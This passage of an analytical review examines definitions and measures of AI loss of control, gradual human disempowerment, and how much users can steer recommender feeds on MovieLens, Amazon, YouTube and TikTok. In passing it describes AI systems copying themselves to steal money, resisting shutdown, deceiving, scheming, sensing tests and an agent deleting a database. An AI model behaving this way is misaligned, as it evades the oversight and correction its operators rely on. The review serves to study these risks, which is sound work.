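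| Threshold that Stix and colleagues use | $1.4 billion | 62 |
| An AI system steals money through copies of itself | $3 billion | 64 |
| An email assistant makes people anxious | $6.32 billion | 66 |
| Lowest scenario cost given in the main text | $30 billion | 71 |
| War between the United States and China | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| A pandemic kills 25–35% of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Human extinction | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

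Because the scale is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points and a doubling adds only 2. Rough estimates are therefore good enough to place a scenario, but distances on the graph are misleading. A loss of $1 million scores 41, about two-thirds of the threshold score, but it is less than a thousandth of the threshold cost. "Bounded" includes both a theft of a few billion dollars and the deaths of at least two billion people, since in each case the survivors could in principle recover.

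The paper gives inconsistent figures for its cheapest scenario. A note to the graph puts the lowest cost at $30 billion, but the appendix lists scenarios at $3 billion and $6.32 billion. If the appendix is right, the cheapest scenario costs about twice the threshold rather than more than 20 times. All the scenarios would still lie above the threshold, but the gap between them and ordinary accidents would be much smaller.

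### What a cost estimate leaves out

A more serious limitation is that each scenario has only one cost estimate, which serves as its score for both severity and persistence. Every point on the graph therefore lies on the diagonal. Suppose one failure costs $10 billion in a single day and then ends, while another costs $1 billion a year for ten years because nobody can stop it. Both score 68 on both axes, although the first is more severe and the second more persistent. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that cost may be an imperfect proxy. They justify using one figure by arguing that longer disasters usually cost more, and they treat severity and persistence as nearly equivalent for the scenarios they plotted.

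The email assistant is a counterexample from Stix and colleagues' own list and the scenario most like a recommender. In the story, by Critch and Russell (2023), the assistant gradually makes people more anxious about writing to one another and quicker to take offence. Nobody notices for years, partly because the product's creators measured how much people used it and never asked how they felt. The assistant doesn't escape or resist anyone. Stix and colleagues assume that it gives an anxiety disorder to an extra 1% of the 274 million adults in the United States and multiply those 2.74 million people by $2,305 in yearly medical costs. The result, $6.32 billion, covers only one year, so it leaves out how long the harm lasts, which persistence should measure. If the harm lasted five years at the same rate, it would cost $31.6 billion and score 71.

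Requiring a price also affects which scenarios are listed. The other 28 were left out because nobody could put a reasonable figure on them, but they aren't necessarily less likely or less serious. Stix and colleagues note that extinction is easy to price, which may partly explain why it accounts for a third of the list. They priced it by averaging the world's total wealth with an older estimate that valued each life at $50,000.

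Cost measures harm rather than loss of control. A user who is happy with her feed but could not change it if she wanted to loses no money, so she adds nothing to the score. Conversely, an operator might cause billions of dollars of damage with a system that it fully controls. Small losses count only when someone adds them up. If a feed wasted $14 worth of each user's time a year, 100 million users would reach the $1.4 billion threshold, though none of them would notice much.

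Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because of its "uncertain nature", but they include it when a source equates it with extinction. One of their Strict scenarios, from Dung (2025), describes humanity permanently losing the ability to determine its own future. They gave this scenario a price because Dung considers extinction the most likely form it would take. If people survived in comfort but without any say in their future, the method would have nothing to count.

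### Losing control without an event

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control through many small steps as AI changes the economy, culture and the state, even if no system escapes or deceives anyone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* summarises the argument as saying that people could end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

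The argument is that these institutions serve people as well as they do partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. This gives people leverage even where they have no vote, since they can strike, move away or stop paying attention. As AI takes over people's work, institutions depend on people less and have weaker incentives to serve them. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison, because a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has one less reason to listen to them.

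Each of the three systems can drift for its own reasons. Competition pushes firms to automate if automation is cheaper, and a culture may favour whatever machines produce most successfully. A government may automate its services to save money. Drift in one system can also speed up drift in the others, for example when firms that depend little on human workers use their wealth to influence elections or the media. It then becomes harder to use one system to correct another, as when voters regulate an industry.

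Disempowerment may be relative or absolute. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people earn 60 of them by working. If AI raises production to 400 units and people earn 80, their share falls from 60% to 20%. They are relatively disempowered because they direct less of the economy, even though they can buy a third more than before. If they earn only 40 units, they are absolutely disempowered because they can also buy less than before. A measure of living standards would detect only the absolute loss.

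Recommenders could contribute to such a drift in culture. Suppose two news sites employ editors to choose their front pages. One site finds that a recommender brings in more readers and lets it fill the lower half of its page, and the other does the same to keep up. A few years later, both have dismissed their editors, and their journalists write the kinds of stories the recommenders promote. Each delegation was sensible and no system disobeyed anyone, but the editors, and the readers who used to write to them, gradually lost control of the news, with no single date marking the loss.

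Some institutions that otherwise define loss of control by extreme outcomes have since recognized that it could also happen gradually. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Kulveit and colleagues and accepts that loss of control could happen as AI systems slowly gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. Stix and colleagues also call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", in which it may be hard to tell when people lost control, but their scale can't register such a loss until the damage occurs.

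### Replies to the gradual account

Bengio and colleagues consider whether small losses of individual autonomy might accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they cross some threshold. They call this "highly speculative" and add that researchers have no empirical methods for detecting or measuring the combined effect. This describes the evidence fairly. Without such methods, the lack of observed cases doesn't count against the mechanism, but supporters can't yet show that the process is under way.

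Another reply is that the account assumes AI systems will stop serving people, when they may go on doing exactly what their owners want, which would leave someone in charge of each system. But obedient systems can still produce an outcome that nobody chose. In the case of the news sites, both publishers might prefer that both keep their editors, but neither will keep its own if the other doesn't. The disagreement then depends on whether people can make and enforce agreements to hold back from automating. Governments sometimes manage this, and AI might make negotiation easier, but if the state has drifted as well, it may be unwilling to enforce such agreements.

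Ownership also complicates this reply. If a small group owns the systems and controls them, power has moved from most people to a few, but humanity as a whole may have lost none. Kulveit and colleagues frame the problem mainly as one of humans against AI, which makes such transfers easy to overlook, since we can't tell from a fall in the total human share of influence which people lost it. This framing also leaves the baseline unclear, because most people never had much influence over the economy or the state.

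*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also warns that regulators who overestimate the control risks arising from AI systems themselves may neglect more immediate and measurable harms. Regulators already divide their limited resources differently. South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its remit, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The paper still favours continued monitoring because the risk is uncertain. Its warning seems to apply at least as much to gradual disempowerment, for which regulators would not know what to monitor.

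### The search for indicators

Researchers have mostly looked for warning signs in the behaviour of AI models. Chin and colleagues report seven indicators that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues proposed in 2026: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goals that generalise wrongly, and drift in a model or its behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a severity scale that goes up to level 5, where corrective measures no longer work and the harm is widespread. The institute's *Q&A* (2026) defines loss of control as a model departing so far from its authorised limits that a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes.

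The Institute for Security and Technology expects this to happen gradually, as models gain influence over social, economic and other decisions. But the seven indicators describe a model's behavior, so they can miss gradual disempowerment, which concerns what people can still do. In the news sites example, all seven could stay at zero even as the last editor left. The manipulation indicator might register if the recommenders misled readers, but the example doesn't depend on that.

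Tests by developers and safety researchers have the same focus. The Singapore Consensus describes experiments on component abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself or resist being shut down, and cautions that the results are not evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control. According to Chin and colleagues, Meta considers in its policy whether a model can tell that someone is testing it, and xAI measures deception and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. These tests are reasonable if the danger is a model that works against its developer, but they can't detect a loss of control that occurs while every model behaves as intended.

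Kulveit and colleagues propose estimating human disempowerment directly. The obvious statistics, such as the share of output or decisions that comes from AI, rise whenever people delegate, whether or not they lose any control. A bank that automates nine-tenths of its lending decisions may only have delegated them. If it has also dismissed everyone who knew how to assess a loan, the statistic is the same but the bank has much less control. An indicator of gradual loss would therefore have to measure people's ability to correct systems and do without them over many years. According to Bengio and colleagues, such research on autonomy is difficult because outside researchers have little access to data on how people use AI systems and because there is no agreed definition of autonomy in this setting.

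### Which losses fall through

The approaches differ most clearly on ordinary cases. The deleted database is a loss of control under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and a literal reading of the European code. It is only a Deviation under Stix and colleagues' definitions, and it doesn't meet the definition used by Bengio and colleagues. It also falls largely outside Kulveit and colleagues' account, because the owner could stop using the agent the next day and would have lost no lasting influence. Definitions built around events are good at identifying failures like this one, where a system broke an instruction, but they are less useful when the instruction itself was the problem.

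Suppose judges across a country come to follow a risk score in nearly every case. No model has broken its instructions, so the event-based definitions don't apply. Stix and colleagues' method would count only the financial cost of bad decisions, if anyone could estimate it. Bengio and colleagues would call this passive loss of control and leave it out of the chapter on loss of control. Only the gradual account treats it as central, and even then it might not cover a single court, because it concerns whole societies.

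These approaches can miss a case common on social media, in which an operator changes the weights in its ranking formula and users who liked the old order can't get it back. The operator directs its system as reliably as before, so nobody has lost control under the official definitions. The damage may be too small or too hard to price for Stix and colleagues' scale. The case also doesn't fit Kulveit and colleagues' account well, because the users lost power to other people, not to AI. Chin and colleagues' definition does count it as a loss of control.

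## How far can users change what a recommender shows them?

A user who is tired of her feed can click on other things, change her ratings, press "Not interested" or look for a setting. How much control this gives her depends on how much the feed can change in response, how much effort that takes, and whether the buttons work as labeled. Researchers calculate the range of possible recommendations from the recommender's model, estimate the effort from rating histories, and test the buttons with volunteers or simulated accounts.

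### The best a user can do

Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, asked which items a user could get a recommender to show her, regardless of what she would probably do. They call an item reachable if some permitted change to her ratings makes the system recommend it. The permitted changes depend on the interface. One site may let her correct old ratings, while another only records how she reacts to the next few items.

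This version gives a yes or a no, which suits a system that always shows the items with the highest scores. Some systems choose partly at random, for example to learn about items that few people have tried. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, therefore defined reachability as a probability:

ρ\*(*u*, *i*) = max P(the system shows item *i* to user *u* after action *a*), over all actions *a* in *A*ᵤ

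*A*ᵤ is the set of everything the user may do, such as every combination of ratings she could give to ten films. For each action, the system recomputes its scores and, from them, the chance that it will show item *i*. Reachability is the highest of these chances. To turn scores into chances, Curmei and colleagues use the softmax rule:

P(*i*) = exp(β*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β*s*ⱼ)

Here *s*ᵢ is the item's score, the sum runs over the candidates, and β sets how strongly the system favours high scores. At β = 0 the system is equally likely to pick any candidate, and at a very large β it nearly always picks the top-scoring one.

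Suppose a system with β = 1 chooses one of three films. A documentary scores 0 and the other two films score 1 each, so the documentary's chance of being chosen is 1/(1 + 2*e*), or about 0.16. The user may change her rating of one film she has already seen, which she gave 3 stars out of 5. The documentary's score equals that rating minus 3, and the other two scores don't depend on it. She maximizes the documentary's chance by giving the old film 5 stars, which raises the documentary's score to 2 and its chance to *e*²/(*e*² + 2*e*), or about 0.58. This maximum chance is the documentary's reachability for her.

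Lift is reachability divided by the chance that the item is recommended without any deliberate action by the user. In the example, lift is 0.576/0.155, or about 3.7. Lift and reachability can move in opposite directions, as the table shows for two values of β and two limits on how far the user can raise the documentary's score.

| β | Highest score she can give it | Chance before | Reachability | Lift |
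|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.96 | 106 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.06 | 7.0 |

If the user can raise the documentary's score above its rivals' scores, less randomness gives her more control. If she can raise it only to 0.5, which is still below them, less randomness cuts its reachability from 0.23 to 0.06. Its lift still rises, because the starting chance was so small. Curmei and colleagues prove that, in general, as β grows, reachability approaches 1 for items the user can bring to the top and 0 for all others. An item with high lift may therefore be one she will hardly ever see. Randomness can also give a user a chance of seeing an item without letting her influence that chance. At β = 0, the documentary has a one-in-three chance whatever she does, and its lift is exactly 1.

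Discovery is the share of a user's candidate items whose reachability exceeds a threshold, usually the chance each item would have under a purely random choice. In the first example the threshold is one in three. If the user does nothing, only the two rivals pass, with 0.42 each, so her discovery is two-thirds. She could raise it to 100% by bringing the documentary above the threshold too. Availability is an item's average reachability over all users who might see it. If a second user could raise the documentary's chance to only 0.10, its availability across the two of them would be 0.34. Dean and colleagues had used "availability" for the share of all items that at least one user could reach, so percentages from the two papers aren't comparable.

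### Why the calculation is feasible

A real user may be able to change 20 ratings at once, and nobody could try every combination. The problem becomes manageable if each score is an affine function of her ratings, meaning a fixed number plus a weighted sum of them. Taking the logarithm of the softmax rule and reversing its sign gives

−log P(*i*) = log Σⱼ exp(β*s*ⱼ) − β*s*ᵢ

The first term is a convex function, which curves upwards like a bowl, and it stays convex when the scores are affine in the ratings. The second term is then affine too, so it tilts the bowl without changing its curvature. Making P(*i*) as large as possible therefore means finding the bottom of the bowl, and a search can't get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest. This also requires the permitted ratings to form a convex set, such as every value between 1 and 5. Whole-star ratings don't form a convex set, so the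 audits let simulated users give ratings such as 3.7.

Two widely used kinds of model, matrix factorisation and neighbourhood models, have affine scores. Matrix factorisation represents each user and item as a list of numbers, called factors, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. When a user changes her ratings, the system updates her list and, in these audits, keeps the items' lists fixed. Neighbourhood models predict her rating of an item as a weighted average of her ratings of similar items. The neural networks behind many large platforms generally don't have affine scores, so this shortcut doesn't apply to them.

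### Films that no rating can bring to the top

Some items will never be shown to any user, whatever that user does. Suppose a model describes films only by how much action and romance they contain, and users by how much weight they give to each.

| Film | Action | Romance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

If her weights are *x* and *y*, film C scores 0.4(*x* + *y*). When at least one weight is positive, this is at most 0.8 times the larger weight, so C loses to A or B. When neither is positive, C scores zero or less and can't beat D. So a system that always shows the top-scoring film will never choose C ahead of the other three, however anyone rates them. Dean and colleagues prove the general rule that if we plot the films as points and draw the tightest outline around them, only the films at its corners can come first.

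They tested how many films users could reach on MovieLens, a film recommender run by researchers, using about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films. A model with 16 factors per film made only about 60% of the films available to users who had rated fewer than 100. Models with 256 or 512 factors made about 99% available, since an outline in more dimensions has room for more corners. These figures are lower bounds, because the test counts only films proven to be reachable. The films not proven reachable had fewer ratings and lower average ratings than the others. A system that never recommends them collects few new ratings for them, which could keep them out of reach after retraining.

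Curmei and colleagues show that adding one number to each film's list can bring every film within reach without changing any current prediction, so accuracy doesn't require keeping any film out of reach. In the example, we give A and B a third number of 0, C one of 0.82 and D one of 1, so that all four lists have the same length when drawn as arrows. Every user's third weight starts at 0, which leaves the scores unchanged. A user whose later ratings move her weights to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.82 will see C first. The proof assumes that she can rate enough sufficiently varied films and give each one any value, so the result may not hold on a five-star scale.

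A user also needs to control about as many independent ratings as the model has factors before she can freely change how it represents her tastes, so more complex models take more ratings to steer. In a test with 100 users and the 1,000 most-rated films, Dean and colleagues found that complex models gave people with long histories more options, provided they could edit every past rating. When people could only rate five new films, the simplest models gave them the most options. People could reach slightly more of the catalogue by rating five films chosen at random than by rating the five the model expected them to like best.

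### What audits of films, music and news found

Curmei and colleagues calculated reachability for samples of users and items from MovieLens, the music service LastFM and Microsoft News. Their simulated users could change ratings they had already given, rate randomly chosen new items, or rate the items the system was about to recommend. Letting users change more ratings always increased reachability, especially when the recommendations involved little randomness.

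The kind of rating also mattered in a neighbourhood model of the MovieLens data, where users could change their recommendations most by changing old ratings and very little by rating the next items in line. Those items resemble one another, so rating them changes the scores of similar films but hardly affects dissimilar ones. In a matrix factorisation model, the kind of action made little difference on average. The neighbourhood result suggests that users may have little control over feeds that learn mainly from reactions to what they have just shown, although large platforms use different models.

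Bias towards highly rated films also limited what users could do. When users took no deliberate action, the correlation between a film's average rating and its availability was 0.87 for matrix factorisation and 0.95 for the neighbourhood model, where 1 would be a perfect match in rank. When every user took the best possible action, the correlation fell to 0.57 for matrix factorisation but stayed at 0.94 for the neighbourhood model. Users of the neighbourhood model therefore could not have overcome the bias however they behaved. With matrix factorisation they could have overcome much of it, so a similar bias in practice would partly reflect their own choices.

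### Several rounds, and other people's ratings

Each of these calculations covers a single round, but people use a feed for months. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, extended reachability over time. Their future-*k* reachability is

max E[P(the system shows item *j* at step *t* + *k*)], over all rating rules *f*₁, …, *f*ₖ

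A rating rule specifies how the user will rate whatever appears in one round. After each round the system updates, and its new recommendations determine what she can rate next. E denotes an average over the sequences of items that may appear. Past-*k* reachability is instead based on what the system would show her now if she had rated the items from the last *k* rounds differently, with the items themselves held fixed.

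They illustrate the difference with a user whose feed is full of cat videos. If lower ratings in the past would have given her a more varied feed, its narrowness doesn't show that she lacked control. But if she now starts watching dog videos and still sees only cats, that shows a lack of control. In their experiments on MovieLens data, users who could act for five rounds had more influence than users who could act for only one.

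The framework also measures how much one person's ratings can alter another's recommendations, a quantity called instability. In a matrix factorisation model, most pairs of users scored close to 0 or close to 1, so the second user could either hardly affect the first user's recommendations or change them almost completely. A recurrent neural network, which processes each user's history in sequence, was more stable but gave users less ability to change their own recommendations. A system that resists hostile ratings from strangers may therefore also be less responsive to the user herself.

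More randomness makes an item that can't reach the top more reachable but lowers its lift, as the table of lifts shows. The paper doesn't separate these two effects, so its findings about randomness appear to contradict each other. In its experiments, lift sometimes reached about 1,000 at β = 5 but was mostly only slightly above 1 at β = 0.8, where recommendations are more random. Its conclusion, however, says that more randomness increases reachability.

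### What an upper bound leaves out

Reachability is calculated for a user who knows exactly how the model works and acts on that knowledge perfectly. In the documentary example, she would have to know that giving an old film 5 stars brings up a different film. A low value is therefore strong evidence that she lacks control, because even her best possible choices would usually fail. A high value shows only that control is possible. Even a reachability of 0.58 would not give her reliable control, since she would fail to get the documentary in 42% of attempts.

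An outside auditor also needs a great deal of access. Sharma and colleagues offer a method that doesn't require seeing inside the model. The auditor changes the ratings slightly, observes how the recommendation probabilities change, and repeats. The actions this method found increased users' influence, but less effectively than those found with full access. The auditor must still be able to submit altered ratings and see the resulting probabilities, and an ordinary feed shows only the recommended items.

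Many users want to get rid of something rather than find it. We can adapt the formula for them by taking the lowest chance instead of the highest. In the documentary example, a 1-star rating would cut the chance from 0.16 to 0.02. The calculation is harder in general, because the lowest chance occurs with every rating at its minimum or maximum, and 20 ratings have about a million such combinations. Small chances also add up, so if each of 200 videos had an independent 2% chance of being about gambling, a user would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one gambling video.

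### Estimating the effort

Curmei and colleagues' measure treats changing one rating and changing a thousand as equally easy, as long as the interface permits both. Dean and colleagues had earlier assigned a difficulty to each change. For an item the user has not yet rated, the difficulty is the gap between her rating and the one the model predicted. By this measure, they found that reaching a film was easier when people could react to 20 random films than to the 20 with the highest predicted ratings. But the measure assumes that the model's predictions match the user's actual opinions, so that giving a different rating takes effort. If the predictions are wrong, honest ratings would count as difficult.

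Rakova and Chowdhury tried to estimate effort from ratings alone, using a measure they call barrier-to-exit. It is meant to capture how much a user must do before the system recognises that her preferences have changed. For each period *t* and category *i*, such as horror, they first calculate a revealed preference:

*c*ₜⁱ = Σⱼ *m*ₜⱼⁱ × *r*ₜⱼ

Here *r*ₜⱼ is her rating of film *j*, and *m*ₜⱼⁱ is how relevant the category is to that film. They then set an upper and a lower threshold from her recent behaviour:

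*X*ₜⁱ = mean + 2 standard deviations, *Y*ₜⁱ = mean − 2 standard deviations

Both use her revealed preferences in a moving window of recent periods, and the thresholds are then averaged across categories. A change of preference begins when *c* is above the upper threshold, at time *t*ₓ, and ends when it is below the lower one, at time *t*ᵧ. The barrier is the sum of her revealed preferences over that stretch:

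BtE = Σ *c*τⁱ, for τ from *t*ₓ to *t*ᵧ

Suppose the thresholds are 15 and 5, and a user's monthly values for horror are 20, 12, 10, 9 and 2. If we add only the values between the thresholds, her barrier is 12 + 10 + 9 = 31. A user who went from 20 to 2 with a single month at 10 would have a barrier of 10. Rakova and Chowdhury's sum also includes the end points, which gives barriers of 53 and 32.

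The formula doesn't include recommendations, because MovieLens didn't publish the lists it had shown people. The higher figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the first user struggled with the system for longer. That user may have lost interest in horror more slowly. The revealed preference is also an unreliable measure of taste, because every rating adds to it. Five horror films rated one star each count as much as one equally relevant film rated five stars, so someone who watches horror and hates it can appear to like it. Rakova and Chowdhury demonstrated the measure on one MovieLens user and cautioned that it doesn't generalise easily across users.

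### Did Amazon make it harder to change preferences?

Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, applied barrier-to-exit to a commercial system. He started with about 51 million Amazon book ratings from about 15 million people between 1998 and 2018, and kept only the people who had rated more than 20 books. Of these, 50,626 met the measure's definition of having changed a preference.

Amazon's data don't include how well each category fits each book, so Rystrøm estimated this from how often categories appeared together. He counted only the values between the thresholds, and fitted a model in which the logarithm of the barrier depends on the year, the number of ratings in the period, the user and the category. The coefficient for the year was 0.018, which means the barrier grew by about 1.8% a year. Over 20 years this compounds to an increase of about 43% (1.018²⁰ = 1.43).

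The estimate is statistically precise but reveals little about the cause. Amazon's recommender used purchases and browsing as well as ratings, and probably gave ratings less weight. People rate books on Amazon partly to advise other customers, whereas MovieLens users rate films to get recommendations. The active Amazon users in the study had rated 43 books on average, compared with about 740 films for a MovieLens user. Amazon ratings are therefore limited and indirect evidence of what data the recommender had about its customers.

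The people in the study were also unusual. Rystrøm puts them at about 0.1% of all users, although his counts give about 0.3%. The measure excludes anyone who bought books without rating them or rated only a few, and anyone whose preferences never crossed both thresholds. If the recommender had stopped some people from changing at all, they wouldn't appear in the data. The early years also had very few observations, which makes a 20-year trend harder to estimate.

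Because the barrier is a sum, people who rate more books tend to have higher barriers. Rystrøm's coefficient implies that doubling the number of ratings in a period is associated with a barrier about 53% higher, which is more than the whole increase over 20 years. He controls for the number of ratings, so greater activity doesn't automatically explain the trend, but the result depends on the model adjusting correctly for a very strong relationship.

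The study's main limitation is that it has no comparison without the recommender. Readers' tastes may have begun to change more gradually for other reasons, or the range of books and the people who rated them may have changed. Amazon could have separated these explanations by giving randomly chosen customers a different recommender and comparing how quickly each group's recommendations followed a change in taste. Rystrøm acknowledges that he found no "smoking gun" for manipulation. The study shows that a statistic about rating histories rose, but experiments are needed to test whether recommenders in turn change people's preferences.

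### Do YouTube's buttons work?

Experiments on buttons avoid some of these problems because researchers can vary what a user does and observe what the platform shows next. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, reported the largest independent test of YouTube's controls up to then. For the study, 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded more than 567 million video recommendations. According to Screen Rant, the extension collected data from December 2021 to June 2022.

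In a randomised experiment, Mozilla measured how many bad recommendations each of YouTube's own controls prevented. Volunteers could click "Stop Recommending" on a video they didn't want, and the researchers counted later recommendations of similar videos as bad. Research assistants judged the similarity of some pairs of videos, and a machine-learning model judged others.

| Control | Bad recommendations prevented |
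|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Pressing "Not interested" would leave 89 of every 100 unwanted videos a user would otherwise have seen, and the most effective control would leave 57. After one volunteer removed a video about a grandmother's diet of cookie dough from their watch history, similar medical stories kept appearing for three months.

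Mozilla also surveyed 2,758 people, many of whom felt that the controls changed nothing, and concluded that they were right. Its own experiment doesn't quite support that conclusion, because one button prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, which is a substantial effect even if the button is far from reliable. People's sense of control, which the survey measured, can therefore differ from the actual effect measured in the experiment, and people may equally well trust a control that does nothing.

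A YouTube spokesperson, quoted in Bonggolto's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*, objected that the study failed to consider how the company's systems "actually work". The objection has some merit for buttons that are meant to do less than the study tested for. "Don't recommend channel" applies to one channel, so YouTube can follow the request and still recommend a similar video from another channel. Someone who dislikes one video may also want others on the subject. The objection is weaker for "Not interested", since users can reasonably expect it to reduce videos of the same kind. The figures are four years old and come from volunteers who chose to join a study of YouTube's recommendations, so they don't show how well the buttons work for a typical user today.

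### TikTok and the test of going back

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested TikTok's mobile app with software-controlled accounts. It covered three topics (cooking, fitness and sports betting), with five runs for each. Each account first searched for its topic and watched 25 videos from the results. It then scrolled through 200 videos in the For You feed, watching those on the topic to the end and skipping the rest.

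The researchers made four copies of that account by replaying its network traffic, so that all four had the same history. In the second phase, again of 200 videos, two copies skipped everything. The other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not interested". In the third phase, one account from each pair continued as before, while the other went back to watching videos on the topic. Because both accounts in a pair had the same history up to that point, the researchers could trace differences between their feeds to what the accounts did in the third phase. Other accounts, which had never shown an interest in the topic, served as a baseline.

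On TikTok, skipping videos and pressing "Not interested" both reduced the amount of unwanted content, and the button usually worked better. It did so even though the accounts that pressed it had also watched the videos, which TikTok can treat as a sign of interest. But the button is hard to find, because users have to open the share menu or press and hold on a video. Kaplan and colleagues note that some users may not know it exists.

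When accounts resumed watching the topic, many of their feeds filled up with it again, which shows that "Not interested" doesn't work as a lasting instruction. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, and it happened more often with cooking and fitness than with sports betting. Whether a relapse shows a loss of control depends on the user. A quick return is what a responsive feed should deliver to someone who has rediscovered cooking, but for someone trying to give up gambling, a few weak moments could undo many deliberate refusals. The software accounts had no intentions, so the experiment can't distinguish these cases.

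Results like these can also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests about three years later and found significant changes. Small differences in the simulated users, such as slightly different topics or more frequent actions, could also change the results. Data requested from TikTok under European privacy law suggested that in some tests the recommender may have ignored explicit actions by the simulated accounts. If the platform ignored those actions because it suspected the accounts were fake, auditors could wrongly conclude that a button does nothing for real users.

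Studies also disagree on which actions matter most. Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier work in which following accounts and watch time most influenced TikTok's recommendations. *AutoLike* (2025) cites an analysis of real users' data in which liking and following mattered most, and only 30% to 50% of the videos were personalised. *AutoLike* uses software that learns which interactions will steer a new account's feed. Its success shows that a persistent program can steer the feed, much as reachability shows what an expert could do, but ordinary users don't have such a program or the patience to imitate it.

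On X, a user's reactions affect the ranking only indirectly, so we can't calculate from the published formula how many button presses it would take to keep a topic out of the user's feed.

Few people seem to use such controls. Kaplan and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies of several platforms, write that adoption is rare because the controls are hard to use and people doubt they work. This limits how much even an effective control can help users as a whole. If one user in 20 used a control that prevented 43% of their unwanted recommendations, and all users would otherwise have received the same number, the total would fall by only about 2%.

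### What European law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to change them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, it must let users switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the service that shows the content. Under Article 38, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that isn't based on profiling, which means the automated use of personal data to assess things such as a person's interests. One such option is a list of posts from followed accounts in date order.

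These rules make it easier to leave a personalised feed than to steer one. A user who likes her recommendations but wants no gambling posts gains little from a switch that turns off all personalisation. Neither article specifies how much a "Not interested" button must reduce unwanted content. A button that prevents 11% of unwanted content could apparently satisfy Article 27 if the platform describes it accurately.

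The European Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data rather than control over the feed. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including its highly personalised recommender, breached the Act. A Dutch court dealt more directly with users' choices in October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. It ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram an easy way to choose a feed without profiling, and to keep that choice in place when they reopen the app. The order makes it easier to leave the personalised feed, although it doesn't give users more control over what that feed shows.

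## How strongly do recommenders and ad systems steer people?

An operator can change every user's feed at once by changing its ranking formula, while a user who marks a video "Not interested" changes only her own feed, and perhaps not for long. Researchers have measured how ranking changes affect what people click on, watch and think. The effects on clicks are much larger than the effects on opinions.

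### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far an operator can steer the people who use its system. Performative power is the largest average change in participants' data that any action available to the operator could cause:

*P* = max (1/*n*) Σᵤ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*ᶠ(*u*))], over all actions *f* in *F*

Here *n* is the number of participants, *z*(*u*) is participant *u*'s data now, and *z*ᶠ(*u*) is what the data would be if the operator took action *f*. Dist is the distance between the two, and E averages over chance. Suppose an operator could switch to ranking A or ranking B, and the data are the minutes of political video that each of three people watches in a day.

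| Viewer | Now | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 16 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 26 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 36 |
| Average change per viewer | | 8.3 | 6 |

The operator's performative power is 8.3 minutes, because ranking A changes people's viewing more than ranking B does. Comparing averages would suggest the opposite, since ranking A lowers average viewing by 5 minutes and ranking B raises it by 6. Performative power counts both increases and decreases, which partly cancel out in an average.

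Without knowing how a system works or what its operator wants, an investigator can estimate a lower bound on how strongly the operator can steer people. Testing any single action is enough, because the operator's most powerful action must have at least as large an effect. But the result depends on which actions, people and data the investigator includes. On a video platform, the investigator could study viewers, whose watch time changes, or creators, who might make longer videos if the ranking favoured them. The investigator could infer little about one group from a result for the other.

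Alternatives limit this power. In a simplified model, Hardt and colleagues assume that participants will adapt to a system only while the burden of adapting is no greater than the extra value the system offers over their next-best option. Suppose a creator earns $500 a month more on one platform than she could elsewhere, and each minute her videos run longer or shorter than she would like costs her $100 a month. The platform could get her to lengthen or shorten them by up to five minutes, so a change of policy could move her by at most ten minutes. In the model, two firms that offer interchangeable services each have zero performative power in equilibrium. Personalisation increases a firm's power because it lets the firm push each participant to her own limit.

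### What moving a link does to clicks

Hardt and colleagues applied performative power to search advertising, where one action available to the platform is to swap the ads in the top two slots. In a 2015 article by the marketing researchers Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam, ads in slot 2 received an average of 0.02326 clicks per impression, and showing an ad in slot 1 instead added 0.0048. Performative power is therefore at least 0.0048 clicks per impression, provided that the ads one person sees don't affect what others click on.

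The increase is about 21% of the slot 2 rate (0.0048 / 0.02326), or roughly 281 clicks per 10,000 impressions instead of 233. That is a big difference for an advertiser, although more than 97% of impressions lead to no click in either slot. The data are more than a decade old, and search pages have changed a great deal since.

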